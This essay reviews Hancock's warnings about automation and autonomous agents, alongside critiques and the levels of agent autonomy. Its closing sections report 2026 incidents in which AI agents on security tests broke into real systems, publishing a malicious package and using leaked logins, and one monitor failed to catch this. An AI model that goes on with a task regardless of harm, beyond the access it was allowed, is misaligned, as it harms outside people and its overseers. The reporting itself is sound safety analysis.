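Young and Stanton proposed a "cliff-edge" principle for deciding how much automation is too much. They argued that either a person or a machine should control a task, and that designers should hold automation back until it can take over completely and with perfect reliability. Most developers instead add functions as they become possible, so drivers spend years using partial automation.

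In the meantime, Young and Stanton suggested using the same sensors to inform drivers. Adaptive cruise control, for example, adjusts a car's speed to keep its distance from the vehicle in front. One argument for it is that over a quarter of road collisions are rear-end collisions. If drivers have trouble judging how fast they are closing on another car, a display, a warning or better brake lights might help them while they continue to control their own speed. This advice fits the meta-analysis, in which the drawbacks of automation increased most sharply once machines began to choose actions.

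Young and Stanton made an exception to this principle for automating small parts of a task that people do without conscious thought or could not do at all, such as stability control. So their claim that anything between human and automatic control "only causes problems" is too strong even by their own account. It also conflicts with the pilot experiment, where partly automating the targeting improved the steering and did no measurable harm.

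Perfect reliability is also a very high standard, since human drivers are far from perfect. Young and Stanton cited an estimate that automated cars only slightly safer than people could save hundreds of thousands of lives over 15 to 30 years. They answered that the sensors in those cars could make human drivers safer in the meantime. That may be true, but a car that brakes by itself helps a sleeping or drunk driver more than a warning does.

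Another way to keep drivers involved is shared control, in which the person and the machine steer at the same time. For instance, the steering wheel might push gently towards the middle of the lane while the driver holds it and can push back. After debating the question for ten years, De Winter and colleagues agreed that shared control works better in moderately complex surroundings, and that taking turns at control works better in simple ones. Few experiments have compared the two directly.

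The cliff-edge principle would remove the danger that Hancock predicted in 2014, because nobody would need to respond once a machine had taken over completely. But it would not help people who value the task. A driver who enjoys driving would lose it all at once when the machine was ready to take over.

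## How did the concern turn into warnings about autonomous agents?

In 2014 Hancock mostly asked which tasks people should give to machines, a question a designer can answer before building anything. From 2016 he wrote increasingly about machines that might keep changing after their designers released them, and about how to limit them.

### Limits on machines that learn

Hancock explained the difference between automated and autonomous systems on a conference panel, which Brill, Bliss and colleagues wrote up in *Matters of Ethics, Trust, and Potential Liability for Autonomous Systems* (2016). He defined automation as systems that carry out a specific set of largely predictable steps, usually in a repeating pattern, to reach one of a few outcomes fixed in advance. He defined autonomous systems as those that learn from experience and permanently change what they can do as a result. Their actions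 therefore become harder to predict over time.

More commonly, an autonomous system means a machine that chooses its own actions to pursue a goal, with little or no human direction while it runs. Some machines meet only one of the two definitions. A thermostat that adapts to a household's habits learns but is hardly independent, while an armed drone could choose its own targets using software that never changes.

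Hancock's case for limits depends on how machines change over time, because he saw automation and autonomy as successive stages of the same evolution. He expected some automated systems to become autonomous and others to stay simple because their jobs needed nothing more. Autonomous systems would become more opaque as their computing power grew, so designers had to ask early whether they could trust and predict them. Machines would also evolve far faster than people, which left little time to set limits. He predicted that nobody would set them, and blamed the "vacuity of the human species".

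The comparison with evolution is the weak part of this argument, because people decide which machines to build, sell and switch off, and can change their minds. Rapid technical change is a good reason to set limits early, but it doesn't make the outcome inevitable.

In *Imposing Limits On Autonomous Systems* (2017), Hancock called for "human-centred and human favouring constraints" on these machines. He urged practitioners to put users' concerns above technical and financial motives, and again doubted that society would respond. One such constraint would be a cap on speed because, as he later pointed out, an autonomous system need not act at a pace people can follow unless somebody builds in that limit.

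If machines keep learning, designers cannot permanently settle which tasks to automate. A bank might approve a system for screening loan applications based on how the system works that day, but if it learns from its results, it may later reject people on grounds that nobody at the bank considered. The bank then needs a way to restrict or withdraw the system, as well as a good reason for having introduced it.

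Hancock was still addressing practitioners, who may have little power over what their employers build. Two other panellists took up this problem. Joachim Meyer asked whether designers should serve the users of a system or the organisation that hired them, and thought no universally accepted answer was possible. Dietrich Manzey argued that even if society accepts a technology, each engineer must still decide whether to work on it, and those who do share responsibility for the consequences. One engineer's refusal will rarely stop a product, but engineers can at least make that decision themselves.

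### Independence and self-awareness

Hancock's next warning, *Avoiding adverse autonomous agent actions*, appeared online in 2021 and in print in 2022. According to Kieslich (2021), in *Societal Reactions to Hopes and Threats of Autonomous Agent Actions*, Hancock expected machines to become truly independent agents, perhaps soon. He thought this would bring both great promise and threats to human existence, and he suggested how humanity could prepare.

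Hancock also returned to his phrase "isles of autonomy". In *The Intentions of Washing Machines*, a commentary on the paper, Harper explained that the phrase means today's machines are autonomous only at particular moments, and that people control and manage them the rest of the time. A washing machine runs its cycle by itself, but people assemble it, switch it on and eventually take it apart.

Richard Harper, a social scientist at Lancaster University, took Hancock's main claim to be that a machine that learns will eventually become self-aware. He objected that no research in human factors showed this, and that Hancock had cited none. He also argued that people who are aware of their intentions can discuss them and decide not to act on them, so a self-aware washing machine should be able to refuse to do the washing, or choose to be a search engine instead. Harper admitted that this sounded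 fatuous, but thought it followed from Hancock's claim.

Harper's objection is good, since a machine could keep getting better at washing clothes without forming any view about whether to wash them. But he also argued that AI succeeds by sticking to particular tasks, and that machines that tried to go beyond them would fail, as earlier attempts at general intelligence had. That argument has not held up well, because general-purpose AI models can now plan and carry out many kinds of task from a single instruction, and nobody had to establish first whether they were self-aware. A reader can therefore agree with Harper about self-awareness and still worry about independent agents.

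Kieslich wrote about public opinion rather than technical forecasts. He agreed with Hancock that the growth of AI was unstoppable, but warned that the public might expect too much of autonomous agents or fear them too much. Hancock's proposed limits on machines would need public support. Warnings about extinction might win that support, or they might frighten people into backing badly chosen rules. Hancock seems to have accepted that risk. In 2023 he recalled the psychologist John Watson's view that a balanced argument makes no impact, and took it as a reason to state his own case starkly.

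### The human worker

In another essay for *Ergonomics*, Hancock argued that the age of the human worker is waning. He granted that people will always be necessary to themselves, but he saw no guarantee that they will always be needed for work. Employers seeking profit will use machines once they are cheaper than people. Nobody voted on whether to have mines without miners or dairy farms without farmers. The profit motive explains the spread of automation better than the complaint that designers automate whatever they can.

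Hancock also explained why people might not notice what they had lost. Each generation treats the world it grows up in as normal, so occupations can disappear from memory as well as from the economy. Small losses could therefore add up without anybody objecting. But people may also fail to miss something because it wasn't worth much. Few people today miss carrying water from a well, for example. Hancock would have to show that a forgotten activity was valuable, because people forgetting it is not evidence either way.

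Hancock's forecast about jobs rested partly on the design of workplaces. Robots become more capable while employers rearrange work to suit them, so he thought many workplaces might eventually have no room for people. He gave tree-trimming as an example of a job that robots might be able to do but not yet cheaply enough, and expected the example to go out of date soon.

Other parts of the forecast were more speculative. Hancock suggested that autonomous systems might act, and even die out, faster than people could perceive. He also predicted that these systems would obstruct laws meant to protect human workers, at first for reasons that sounded sensible, such as safety. He offered little evidence for this prediction, and employers who wanted cheaper labour could weaken such laws without autonomous systems.

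Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist who had also commented on Hancock's earlier paper, was more hopeful about human expertise. He sent Hancock a list of eight kinds of expertise, including perception, social skill, tool use and the ability to reflect on one's own performance. Hancock quoted the list, but he thought it was the Fitts list in a new form and expected machines to overtake people in these areas too.

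That may be true of most of the list, but the last item was accepting moral and legal responsibility. A machine cannot acquire responsibility just by performing well, because people must be able to hold somebody to account. A hospital could use a machine that diagnosed patients better than any doctor and still need a person to answer for the diagnoses. But that person might have to approve thousands of decisions without being able to check them, which would put them in much the same position as Bainbridge's bored but responsible operator.

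Hancock conceded that people might still be doing most of the world's work in 2023, but thought this would soon change. He gave no date for this change, so the forecast is hard to test.

Hancock offered one test of his pessimism in 2023. An open letter had called for an immediate pause in large-scale AI development, and he predicted that no pause would happen. He was right that AI developers would not stop together. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) still supported coordinated and verifiable pacing of the most advanced AI, partly so that safety research could keep up. Hancock's account of profit would not lead one to expect this much support from a company that sells AI, but the company gives up little by offering it until somebody imposes a limit.

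### How much did the 2014 essay anticipate?

In his later work, as in 2014, Hancock wanted people to ask whether they should build a machine before asking whether they could. He also still distrusted commercial pressure and wanted designers to set limits in advance.

Hancock's later warnings were about machines that might escape human control, whereas his 2014 argument applies even to a machine that works perfectly. An obedient and completely safe agent would avoid most of the dangers he later warned about, yet it could still take over every activity that makes life enjoyable. Nobody could object on the grounds of enjoyment to a machine that did only hated chores, but it could still be dangerous if people couldn't stop it.

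The 2014 essay anticipated Hancock's later remedy, but it is misleading to say that it also anticipated the threats of independent, self-aware machines or human extinction. Those worries also have an earlier source in his work, since he had contrasted a human nightmare with a "machine dream" as early as 1997.

### The argument from control

People can oppose fully autonomous machines without predicting that machines will become self-aware. Shneiderman (2021) blamed an "autonomy-first" design approach for past harms that did not require machines to have intentions of their own, including stock market flash crashes, deadly failures of autonomous missile systems in the second Iraq War and the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes.

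Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues at the AI company Hugging Face made the most systematic version of this argument in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025). They defined an AI agent as software that can make plans suited to its context in unpredictable surroundings. They doubted that such agents had mental states or genuine agency in the philosophical sense, and were concerned instead with how much control people give up, which they divided into five levels.

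| Level | What the AI model decides | What people still control |
|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | Nothing about how the program runs | Everything |
| Router | Which of several set paths the program takes | How each function works |
| Tool call | Which tool to use, and with what inputs | Which functions the program carries out |
| Multi-step agent | Which steps to take, and whether to continue | Which functions exist |
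| Fully autonomous agent | What new code to write and run | Nothing |

Mitchell and colleagues drew on research, product marketing, industry surveys and news reports to consider how each level of autonomy affected values such as safety, privacy and efficiency. Some benefits grew with autonomy, because an agent that needs less guidance can give more help, for example to a blind person navigating a building. But the risks to safety, security and privacy grew too. At the first four levels, developers control the code an agent can use and can limit what it does, such as by stopping it from communicating with outsiders. An agent that writes and runs new code without such limits could cause security breaches that its developers did not foresee.

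They concluded that developers should build only semi-autonomous agents, with reliable ways for people to override them. As evidence, they cited a false alarm in 1980, when computers indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were heading for North America. Bomber crews rushed to their stations, and people discovered the mistake only by checking one warning system against another.

The argument improves on Hancock's by giving designers a fairly definite place to stop and by avoiding the doubtful step from learning to self-awareness. But Mitchell and colleagues support it only with examples and reasoning, and they did not measure how quickly risk rises from one level to the next. Automating more of a task also doesn't always mean giving up more control. For example, a modern lift runs the whole journey automatically, but the passenger chooses the floor.

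An agent's safety also depends on the limits around it. An agent that writes and runs code may be fairly safe inside a sealed test environment but may not be with an open internet connection. In 2026, several AI agents turned out to have connections that their testers did not know about.

### Reckless agents

Anthropic assessed four incidents in which versions of its Claude models broke into real outside systems. Each model was taking a security test that required it to retrieve a hidden piece of information from a fictional target. Each was told in its instructions that it had no internet access, but it did have access because somebody had misconfigured the test environment.

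In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 needed a phone number to register an email address, so it looked for cryptocurrency to buy a number. When that failed, it used a free email service to open an account with PyPI, the public library that supplies most software written in Python. It then published a malicious package there. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used login details that one of them leaked to enter a security company's database.

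Throughout the run, the model treated all this as a simulation in its reasoning. Anthropic's researchers restarted the run from several points with stronger hints that the network was real. The model acknowledged possible harm more often but behaved much the same, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The researchers described the problem as biased reasoning combined with recklessness, a willingness to continue the task even when this could cause harm. They found no goals beyond the assigned task and no attempt to evade oversight. Anthropic was judging its own products, but it also agreed to give METR, which evaluates AI models, wide access for an independent investigation.

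These cases support Hancock's call for limits more than they support his reasons for it. The models did not need to rebel or become self-aware to do damage. They also fit his definition of autonomy poorly, because they learn mainly in training, before anyone gives them the task.

In these tests, a machine that could refuse a task would have been safer. Harper took this ability as a sign of self-awareness and imagined it as a nuisance. An internal research model at Anthropic abandoned its attack as soon as it concluded that its target was real, although it usually carried on when the researchers re-ran the test. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it had been unable to abort its task.

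Anthropic believed that none of the four incidents would have happened if the test environments had been properly cut off from the internet. But the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) had deliberately switched on internet access for a security challenge, which was its standard practice at the time, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). UK AISI ran the challenge 122 times with several models and found that agents had acted against real people or organisations in ten runs. Nine of those ten were among Mythos 5's 43 attempts. When Anthropic recreated parts of its own incidents, Mythos 5 took severely harmful action about 80% of the time in one test, while two newer models behaved in similar ways about 30% of the time.

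Hancock had warned that machines would act too fast for people to follow. In Anthropic's four incidents, each run involved about 10 to 34 hours of work, so a person could have watched it. The difficulty was the number of runs. Anthropic didn't discover one January incident until August, and then searched about 481 million records for others. An initial scan picked out 9.2 million records, which Claude then reviewed.

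Using machines to watch other machines avoids the human problem of staying alert, but machine monitors can fail in other ways. A monitor that Anthropic tested, which reads a model's reasoning after the event, missed the Mythos 5 case because it wrongly concluded from that reasoning that the network was simulated. Newer monitors that can block an action while the model is running reliably caught these behaviours in Anthropic's tests.
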